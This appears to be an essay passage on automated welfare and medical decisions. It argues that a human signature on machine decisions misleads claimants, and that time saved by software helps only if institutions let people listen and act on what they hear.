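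The signature is most effective at winning acceptance, which it does by letting claimants falsely believe that a person has considered their case. This may leave them worse off than an openly automated decision would, because a tenant who believes it has less reason to send her letter again.

A machine without empathy can also help people show more of it, if it gives them more time for each other. Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day and spends six minutes on the notes for each. Software that halves that time would save her an hour a day. She could then spend 12 more minutes with each of the five patients who are getting bad news, which is long enough to learn about plans such as a wedding in June. A welfare agency could similarly let a machine approve straightforward claims and have officers phone everyone whose payment the machine proposes to stop.

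The time helps only if what people say can change the decision. If the agency's form has no place for the tenant's explanation, or the officer has no power to act on it, a phone call will be kinder than a letter but won't help her any more. The institution also has to be willing to pay for the hour to be spent listening. A hospital that fills it with four more appointments will treat more patients, which may well be the better use of it, but the doctor will know each of them no better than before.
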